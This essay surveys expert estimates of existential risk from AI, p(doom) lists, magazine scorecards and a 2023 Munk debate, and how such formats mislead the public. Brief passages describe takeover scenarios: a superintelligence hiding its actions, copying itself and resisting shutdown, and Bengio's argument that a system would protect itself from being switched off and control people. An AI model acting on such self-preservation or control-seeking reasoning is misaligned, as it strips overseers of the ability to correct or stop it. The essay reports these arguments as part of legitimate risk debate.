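# AI risk in films, games and cards, and what the public learns from them

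## What do experts disagree about, and what would it mean to inform the public?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Most people who worry about it are thinking of future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, and superintelligence means one far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. The worry stems from the technical problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A weak system that pursues the wrong goal is a nuisance, but pessimists think a superintelligent one could hide what it was doing, copy itself and resist every attempt to shut it down.

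Researchers often summarise their views on AI risk as p(doom), a rough estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number is less precise than it looks because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from named experts that range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, partly because their definitions and assumptions differ.

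A single number also doesn't show what people disagree about. Two researchers can agree that superintelligence would be deadly but disagree about whether anyone will build it this century. A third may share either researcher's forecasts and still object that the subject draws attention away from harms already under way.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The best-known survey of AI researchers' views dates from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% answered, or 2,778 people. Each respondent got one of three similar questions at random. The 1,321 who got the plainest wording estimated the chance that future advances in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly lasting and severe way. Their median answer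 was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

The mean (16%) is about three times the median (5%) because high answers pull it up. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. Nobody can answer less than zero, so an answer in the lower half is at most five points below the median, while an answer of 70% is sixty-five points above it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzes the same 1,321 answers and reports that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%. "Experts say 5%" and "experts say 16%" are both poor summaries of a group this spread out. A more useful summary is that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave the catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance.

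The wording of the question affected the answers. One version asked about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the 661 people who saw it gave a median probability of 10%. That is twice the figure for AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way those advances could end badly and so cannot be more likely. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research with no known skill at forecasting.

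Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption. Dietterich argued that once respondents have made it, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see money go to a careful analysis of each risk.

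The point about assumptions applies to the question on long-run effects, where respondents were told to assume such a machine and gave a mean probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome. It doesn't apply to the famous question, which produced the 5% and 16.2% figures and included no such instruction. Dietterich's broader complaint still holds, that people asked in a survey for a probability of extinction will give one even if they have never worked one out.

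Other critics noted that some of the survey's funding came from organisations concerned with existential risk, and suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who led the work, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that campaigners produced the result. Grace does concede that nobody can tell how much of the 5% represents extinction and how much represents some other permanent disempowerment.

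Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but in late 2025 she was still describing the results as coming soon. More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026 on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

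Some estimates are higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, its 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. The study counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so these estimates are not directly comparable with the 5% figure.

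| Survey | What would have to happen | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
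| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable social damage | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", one of the 24 risks |

### How soon, and by what route?

The 2023 respondents in aggregate gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060. When the 2023 respondents were asked about automating all occupations, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. They were close to evenly split on whether AI systems that do nearly all research would speed up technological progress, including AI progress, more than tenfold within five years. This argument matters most to people who expect trouble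 soon, and the median answer put the chance that it is broadly right at 41–60%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newer panel's forecasts for AGI, using a definition that excludes physical work. The system must be on sale, must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065.

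Such forecasts quickly become outdated. The same experts guessed that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

Experts also differ on how the harm would come about. The simplest division is between people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Kauk uses four categories from earlier research by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues: malicious use, a race that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents in careless organisations, and "rogue AI" that escapes control. These call for different remedies, since a law against bioweapons does nothing about a race between companies. Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the joint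 most severe risks, and placed extreme centralisation of power among the top five. Competitive dynamics and centralisation both start with what companies and governments do. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, complained that its extinction questions did not specify any mechanism.

### Present harms or future ones?

Van Erven also complained that vague talk of extinction is a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. The best evidence that many researchers worry more about other things comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked them to write down the one thing about AI that most worried them. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation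 in 8.8%, jobs in 7.1% and existential risk in 3.4%.

This does not contradict the 2023 survey. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still lose more sleep over misinformation, which is already here. Grace and colleagues found the same people holding both kinds of worry: 86% of those they asked thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The coding of the London answers also scattered some neighbouring fears, with 4.0% of answers under alignment and control and another 1.0% under disempowerment. (One answer could carry up to three codes, so the shares do not simply add up.)

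Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty. Grace objects that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, though O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The figures differ because 7.6% of those invited started the questionnaire, but only about 4% gave the answers that the team analysed. Neither survey got responses from anywhere near half the field.

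In London, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of that group, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. The sceptics were much more likely to name hype.

### How the dispute reached a mass audience

These arguments had made the news before, notably in May 2023, when many prominent AI scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They drew far more attention after 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, both leading AI companies, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's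 extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

Both men qualified their warnings. Hubinger's post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, called the risk from present models low and said the danger would come from a superintelligence produced by AI improving itself. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. But the line about extinction was what spread, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* notes. Axios added that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while everyone else hears it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say before take-off that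 the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

"The people building AI" is also a claim about expert opinion, and anyone who first learned about the subject from that post would have a lopsided idea of what experts think. Hubinger's estimate is far above the typical one. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave only a 5% chance by 2050 to a catastrophe much smaller than extinction. Hubinger may be right and the panel wrong, but readers can't weigh the two estimates without knowing that they differ.

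### Five things a film or game might do

A film, a game or a viral post can affect its audience in several ways, and success in one is no guarantee of success in another:

1. Attention: people watch it, play it, share it or talk about it.
2. Knowledge of the arguments: they can explain why an AI system might escape control, and why other researchers doubt that it will.
3. Concern: they worry more than they did, or less.
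4. An accurate picture of expert opinion: they know roughly how many researchers hold which view.
5. Action: they vote differently, give money, write to a legislator or change career.

Informing people means improving their knowledge of the arguments or of what experts think. This may make them more concerned, but a film's soundtrack may also do that without informing them. On many AI questions, more concern would move the public further from expert opinion. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate samples from a list of 71 possible AI capabilities and effects. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did.

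Knowing the arguments about AI risk is different from knowing what experts think, even for experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI specialists, found that many highly skilled ones had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Chatbots are a poor guide to how expert opinion is divided. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, which suggests an agreement that human researchers do not have.

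A film can make people more worried about AI while making their picture of expert opinion less accurate. Suppose 200 people see a thriller in which every scientist is certain that the end is near. Before the film, they rate their worry about AI at 4 out of 10 on average, and guess that 45% of AI researchers would give an AI catastrophe at least a 10% chance. Afterwards, their worry averages 7 and their guess is 90%. The true share in the 2023 survey was between 41% and 51%, so the film turned an accurate guess into one that was far too high. A producer who had asked only about worry would have missed this and judged the film a great success at educating the public.

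### What a study can show

A one-off survey can show what a group thinks, which is what Grace and O'Donovan wanted to find out, as long as the people who answer resemble those who do not. It is a weak tool for measuring influence. If people who saw the thriller are more worried than people who did not, the film may have worried them, or they may have chosen to see it because they were already worried.

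In a pre/post survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after, as in the invented case. This shows how much the answers changed, but not why, unless there is a comparison group. A researcher who questioned the thriller's audience on 7 September 2026 and again three days later could easily have credited the film with the effect of Coxon's post. The first questionnaire may itself set people thinking, and some will guess what the organisers hope to hear. The audience may also be unusual, like the one in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), whose median estimate of the risk was around 50% before the event began.

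A randomised experiment might randomly assign half the participants to watch the thriller and half to watch something unrelated. With enough people, the two groups start out much alike, so a clear difference afterwards comes from the film. Grace and colleagues' survey included a small experiment of this kind. Respondents were randomly assigned different wordings, so the wording is the most likely reason that one group's median was 10% and another's was 5%.

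Experiments also have limits. When researchers pay people to sit through a film, the results reveal little about how much attention the public would give it, because cinema-goers can walk out or stay at home. Questions asked right after the film cannot show whether an effect lasts until the following month. And if researchers ask only about worry, even a randomised experiment cannot show whether anyone learned anything.

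## What do scorecards and trading-card profiles of experts tell a reader?

A simple way to show the public that experts disagree is to name them and say where each one stands. *The AI Apocalypse*, in the August 2023 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, covered 22 well-known figures in AI. The editors searched news articles, social media and books for each person's public statements and summarised their beliefs. They then used their own judgment to assign each person a yes, no or maybe on two main questions: whether large language models (the systems behind chatbots) could lead to AGI, and whether AGI could bring civilisation down. They invited anyone who felt misrepresented to write in, and promised to fix the entry.

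The experts' views differed widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as a clear sign that AGI was imminent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought AGI was no closer than it had been 30 years earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had long argued that an AI far more capable than people would probably escape the digital world and methodically destroy civilisation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such scenarios as science fiction.

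The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI* reports that eight of the 22 thought language models could lead to AGI, and four thought AGI could lead to doomsday. The other 18 include experts who answered "maybe" on doomsday as well as those who answered "no", so the count doesn't show that all 18 ruled it out.

The profiles reminded the technology blogger Stephen Arnold of the picture cards that children used to get with bubble gum. In *AI Bubble Gum Cards*, Arnold (2024) suggested that the magazine could sell the cards as digital collectibles or in physical packs with gum. He also suggested a film in which AI experts with opposing ideas fight in a video-game world.

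Arnold was joking, but the comparison is useful. An expert's card may look like a baseball card, but a batting average records what a player has already done, and there is no such record behind a verdict on an event that has never happened. The film would have a similar problem, because a fight needs a winner and nobody yet knows who is right.

### What a one-word verdict loses

The scorecard's four out of 22, or 18%, is a share of people, so it isn't comparable to the median of 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which is an estimate of a probability. The most comparable survey figure is the share of respondents, 41% to 51%, who gave a catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance. Even that comparison only works if a "yes" on the scorecard means "at least one in ten", and the editors set no such threshold.

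The table shows three imaginary panels of 22 experts, with a "yes" for anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more.

| Panel | The four who get a "yes" | The other 18 | Verdict | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% each | 1% each | 4 of 22 | 18.1% |
| B | 15% each | 1% each | 4 of 22 | 3.5% |
| C | 15% each | 9% each | 4 of 22 | 10.1% |

All three panels get the same score. Panel A contains four people who are almost certain of disaster and 18 who barely worry about it. In panel C, everybody sees a serious risk and they hardly disagree. A reader who sees only the verdicts can't tell these panels apart, or an expert at 15% from one at 95%.

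The word "could" also makes the answers harder to interpret, because someone who puts the chance of doomsday at 1% may well agree that AGI *could* cause it. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, whether anyone could put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. News articles quoted only the end of his reply, so *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* gives more of it. Hinton laughed, said the chance was somewhere between naught and 100 percent, and added that it was "not inconceivable". An editor could reasonably file that reply under either "yes" or "maybe".

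A "no" on the doomsday question is just as hard to interpret. LeCun gives that answer, but so does a middle group of researchers whom IEEE Spectrum describes as extremely worried about lost jobs, biased systems and mass-produced propaganda.

The editors did not choose the 22 people at random, or claim to. They apologised for leaving out readers' favourite pundits and asked for nominations. Even in a random sample of 22 researchers, four yeses would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 40%. I expect any list of famous people to lean towards the extremes, since people can become famous for holding a striking opinion.

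### Lists of p(doom) figures

Percentages seem to fix some of this, since they distinguish an estimate of 15% from one of 95%. One of the best-known collections is the *List of p(doom) values*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. It ranks 22 named people from most to least pessimistic, including a blogger, the founder of a cryptocurrency and a head of the US Federal Trade Commission as well as AI researchers.

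PauseAI lists familiar dangers, such as a gunshot wound to the chest and a shark attack, among the experts' estimates. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette appears just below Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Its odds are one in six, or about 17%, which anyone can check by counting the chambers, while Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is a personal judgment about something that has never happened. The comparison makes his estimate easier to imagine but also makes it look more solid than it is. PauseAI does warn that many of the figures have no time horizon, which makes them hard to compare. The page ends by inviting readers to join the campaign.

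A card has room for only one estimate of AI risk per expert, but Hinton has given two. In 2024 he said that his personal impression was a risk of more than 50%, and went on to explain that 10% to 20% was plausible once he allowed for the possibility that other experts were right. Later sources have given different figures for him. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how a risk of extinction should affect economic decisions, took its estimates from PauseAI's page and put Hinton at about 50%. In September 2026 Axios gave his figure as 10% to 20%.

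Hinton has never claimed much precision for either estimate. According to Nolan, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton called the 10% to 20% a "wild guess". Hinton was more confident that the chance of AI taking control is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and thought pretty much all the experts could accept that range, though some of the people on PauseAI's list would not. Axios quotes Hinton telling CNN that everyone who produces such numbers is "just giving you their gut feeling."

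Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training chatbots on human feedback, was far more careful, and a single number serves Christiano even worse. In 2023 Christiano published a whole set of estimates, each with its own definition:

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because AI takes over | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
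| AI takes over | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

These figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. They also imply that in about half of the cases where AI takes over, most people survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Christiano's view as "about 50%". That is a fair rounding of the last row, but a reader who takes "doom" to mean that everybody dies will get a number more than twice as high as Christiano's estimate for most people dying.

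Christiano's ten-year limit also starts when somebody builds such a system. Someone who accepts the 46% but thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will build one this century should put the overall risk from it at 23% or less. On a list, the two figures would look like a disagreement about how dangerous powerful AI is.

Experts' old answers can stay on display for years. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes 11 prominent researchers. In a quotation from 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, guesses "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubts that anybody has a good estimate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a figure above 80% in 2023 and said it had been about 20% two years before. If the numbers were undated, a reader could mistake either of Hendrycks's figures for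 his current one.

According to the page, all 11 researchers on it signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The page can therefore show that eminent people are worried, but not how common the worry is. The title of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, has the same problem. The post describes an estimate of 10% to 20% as among the lowest "in serious circles", but roughly half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave less than 10%. When the poster asked why readers had voted the post down, someone replied that perhaps the range left people out.

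The strongest criticism of these lists from people who are themselves alarmed is that a p(doom) number doesn't show what someone expects everyone else to do. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't, and that these views call for very different responses. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is an example of the second kind. Meindertsma's p(doom) is 40%, and a note on the entry explains that the remaining 60% is largely the chance that humanity pauses AI development. Somebody who thought a pause impossible and alignment fairly easy could arrive at the same 40%. The book's website complains that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards", and that the habit makes them forget what the numbers mean.

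### How readers interpret experts who disagree

Psychologists have studied how readers interpret presentations of expert opinion on other subjects. Much of their work is about false balance, giving two sides equal space in a way that misstates how many experts hold each view. Critics of climate journalism have complained about it for decades. One remedy, known as "weight of evidence" reporting, is to let both sides speak but also report where most experts stand. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* explains that the BBC and other news organisations have adopted this approach.

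Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers judge expert agreement accurately when they know exactly how many experts take each side. In earlier experiments on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, people who read a balanced article thought experts disagreed more, but they weren't told how many experts held each view. Koehler gave everyone an exact count and also gave some of them one comment from each side. If the count were enough, the comments should have made no difference.

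In the first set of experiments, American participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. Five of the films had mostly good reviews and five had divided the critics. One group also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, with labels explaining how Koehler had chosen them. The participants then guessed each film's overall score out of 100.

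The extra comments slightly narrowed the average gap between participants' scores for good and mediocre films. In the first version, the gap was 35.4 points with the count alone and 34.3 with the comments added. In the third version, where participants had to rate each excerpt before they scored the film, it fell from 35.1 to 30.5. Koehler suspects that the effect would be larger in real news, where a colourful quotation gets more attention than a table. The participants' general impression of the critics changed much more. Those who had read clashing excerpts saw far less agreement among the reviewers than the other participants did.

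The second experiment looks more like a scorecard. Koehler randomly assigned 402 people to see one of four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. Everyone saw the percentages from the vote. Some also saw a comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, each beside a head-and-shoulders silhouette.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
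|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Surge pricing for taxis benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

On the first two statements, where the economists largely agreed, people who saw the two comments thought there was much less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the last two, where the economists were divided, the comments made little difference. It didn't matter whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

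Whether a pair of opposing AI experts would mislead people in this way therefore depends on the question. Researchers' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are spread out, so a reader who concludes that they disagree is right. Some other questions about AI are closer to the carbon tax, with most experts on one side. For example, 78% of the 111 specialists in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If Koehler's result carries over, one card for and one card against that statement would make a large majority look like a split, even with the 78% printed above them.

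Two cards showing extreme probabilities could mislead people about where the middle of the field is. One of Koehler's explanations for the effect is that readers who see two opposing experts divide the whole field in two, and then drift towards the midpoint. The midpoint between LeCun, who is close to zero, and Yudkowsky, who is above 95%, is nearly 50%, about ten times the median in the 2023 survey. Koehler did not ask anyone to estimate a median probability, so it is only a prediction that the cards would mislead readers in this way.

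Later research on climate change supports the worry about false balance. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* (2022) describes a study by the university's own researchers, who found that balanced coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, whatever the source of the contrarian view. But participants gave the contrarian less weight when they read a statement that stressed how widely experts agreed. This is consistent with Koehler, whose participants also used the percentages they saw. A clear statement of expert opinion seems to reduce the distortion, though Koehler's experiments show that it may not remove it.

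None of these experiments was about AI. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, conducted at a book talk in March 2026, was about AI, but it measured how the audience's own view of the risk changed, not what people thought the experts believed.

Readers also have to decide why experts disagree. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, surveyed 342 Americans about 56 forecasts on subjects such as crime, health and terrorism. Each person rated seven forecasts on how often experts disagree about them, how complex and random the events were, and how competent, biased and knowledgeable the experts were. The researchers looked at which of the other ratings rose or fell with the disagreement rating, but did not ask people directly what caused the disagreement.

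Among people who said they knew little about a subject, the more disputed a forecast seemed, the less competent its experts seemed. People who said they knew more tended to connect disputes with bias, such as private interests or ideology. Only people with higher scores on tests of reasoning and numeracy connected disagreement with the complexity and randomness of the world, and they also suspected bias.

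A one-off survey like this can't show that disagreement makes people think less of experts, and the links were fairly weak. Among people with lower test scores, perceived competence accounted for only about 11% of the variation in perceived disagreement. Still, when a card shows a "yes" and a "no" without any reasons, readers have to supply their own, and the results suggest that many might not first think of how hard the future of AI is to predict.

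### What a better card would show

Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* already fixes several of these problems. It groups people by their reasoning about whether humans can control AI from outside. The groups range from people who think such control is enough to people who think alignment is unsolvable. The chart shows a range where somebody gave one. It also marks people who build or fund the systems, with a note that this is an observation about their position and not an accusation of dishonesty. The marks give a reader who suspects bias something definite to look at. The grouping still depends on somebody's judgment about what each person thinks, as the magazine's verdicts did.

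A card should also state the question, and the answer should be recognisable to the person who gave it. For Christiano, the difference might look like this:

| | One-word card | Fuller card |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could AGI lead to doomsday? | Will humanity irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete? |
| Answer | Yes | 46%, of which 22 points are for an AI takeover |
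| Chance that most people die | Not given | 20% within the same ten years |
| Date | Not given | 2023 |
| Compared with the field | Not given | Far above the median of 5% for a similar outcome in the 2023 survey |

The fuller card would still need a sentence on why Christiano expects trouble and another on what evidence would change that view. A reader would learn more about the arguments from those two sentences than from all of the numbers.

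No single card can show how opinion is spread, so the choice of cards matters too. Koehler proposes an experiment in which readers see expert comments in proportion to how common each view is. A deck of 22 that matched the 2023 survey would have nine to eleven researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, and eleven to thirteen who put it lower. The public would not have heard of most of them. Koehler also suggests telling readers that the journalist went looking for experts who disagree. In one vaccine study Koehler reviews, a count of experts worked better alongside a photograph of scientists who represented the majority, so a picture of a crowd might also help. Koehler suspects that a video of two experts debating would make the distortion worse.

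## What happens when the disagreement is staged as a live debate?

Experts can explain their views at greater length in a debate than on a card, and opponents can challenge them. On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers argued before a sold-out hall in Toronto over the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, spoke for the motion. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Yann LeCun spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

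The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four debaters beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the conversations. Tegmark described three ways that AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, or a murderous person might give orders to an obedient one. AI might also outcompete people. Companies that replaced their workers and managers with AI would beat those that didn't, and the same would go for armies and governments, until humans were neither in control nor needed.

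Bengio worried mainly that once many people have AI smarter than humans, someone will almost certainly give it instructions that lead to a catastrophe, through malice or by mistake. He added that even a harmless goal can cause trouble, because a system can't achieve much if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to protect itself, and then to control its surroundings, including the people in them.

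LeCun thought that making AI safe was an ordinary engineering problem, and that asking for a solution now was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to build smarter systems gradually, test them in isolation and give up if they couldn't make them safe. He also argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution in social species, not from intelligence, and said that orangutans have no such urge. Mitchell argued that present systems have no desires, and that society has enough layers of institutions and technology to absorb a shock. She worried that talk of extinction distorts how people think about AI and could make them miss some of its benefits.

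Griffiths also asked which opposing argument they took most seriously. Mitchell said that misuse by bad actors was the only plausible route, though she didn't believe it could destroy humanity. LeCun conceded that chatbots of the current design would be "intrinsically unsafe" if anyone could scale them up to human level, which he doubted. Tegmark didn't name an argument, and instead said he was encouraged that more researchers were taking the risk seriously. Answers like LeCun's help listeners see where a view may be weak, but a speaker who needs votes has little reason to volunteer them on stage.

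The two sceptics also disagreed with each other. LeCun expected superhuman AI eventually and thought people would control it, while Mitchell thought it too distant to worry about. Rapid progress in AI would undermine Mitchell's case much more than LeCun's. The audience could only vote yes or no, so the result doesn't show which sceptic voters believed.

The motion was vague. *Munk Debate on AI*, a later critique, argues that the speakers weren't really debating it as worded. It quotes Tegmark telling the hall that his side was only arguing that the risk is "not zero percent". LeCun called the risk negligible, which is compatible with Tegmark's claim.

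### What a three-point swing means

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. The official result in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) is a win for LeCun and Mitchell, with a three-point swing against the motion that leaves 64% in favour.

That 64% is less reliable than it looks. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Nobody has said how many replied. The recording gives the result as 61% to 39%, which the organisers later changed to 64% to 36%. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards Tegmark and Bengio, also counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie.

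The series had had trouble with its voting before. After a 2018 debate between Steve Bannon and David Frum, the organisers displayed the answers to the wrong question, so Bannon seemed to have won over most of the audience. Opinions had not changed, as CTV News' *Technical error blamed for wrong results at controversial Toronto Munk debate* explains.

Even a perfect count would not show how many people the AI debate persuaded. Munk Debates (2023) introduced an article about the event by saying that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net change. If *a* is the percentage of the audience that moved from yes to no, and *b* is the percentage that moved from no to yes, then 67 − *a* + *b* = 64, so *a* − *b* = 3. Many pairs of numbers fit:

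| Moved from yes to no | Moved from no to yes | Total who switched | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 64–36 |
| 6% | 3% | 9% | 64–36 |
| 20% | 17% | 37% | 64–36 |
| 36% | 33% | 69% | 64–36 |

In the row with a total of 9%, each team converts about 9% of the other's supporters, so the two are equally persuasive. The sceptics still win because they started with twice as many opponents to convert. In the bottom row, everyone who came in as a sceptic leaves alarmed.

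It is also possible that nobody switched. Suppose 1,000 people attended, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and all of them kept their opinions. If 402 supporters and 226 opponents answered the email, the result would be 64% to 36%.

Large movements in both directions do happen. Intelligence Squared US, an American series with a similar format, has recorded individual changes of opinion since 2012, and *Winning a Debate* analyses 88 of its debates. In one, on whether safe spaces are dangerous, support for the motion fell by one point, from 57% to 56%. But 26% of the motion's supporters had switched to opposing it and 44% of its opponents had switched to supporting it, which together make about a quarter of the whole audience. The side arguing for the motion also won more of the undecided voters. It was better at persuading both opponents and undecided voters, but it lost the debate because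 the opposition gained ten points. The same thing happened to one side or the other in six of the 88 debates.

A side that starts with a large majority is therefore at a disadvantage. Seven of the 88 debates began with at least 60% of the audience in favour of the motion, and the opposition won six of those seven. *How to win at Intelligence Squared US* (Drutman, 2016) found the same tendency in the series' 119 debates up to then, most strongly in those on science and technology. The Toronto motion was about technology and started at 67%, so it was likely to lose regardless of the arguments made.

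The total moved perhaps surprisingly little compared with other debates. Drutman found a median swing towards the winner of 15.3 points on science and technology, twice the figure for politics. The Walrus gives 3% to 25% as the usual range at Munk Debates, and Munk Debates' *Mainstream Media Debate* reports a swing of 19%.

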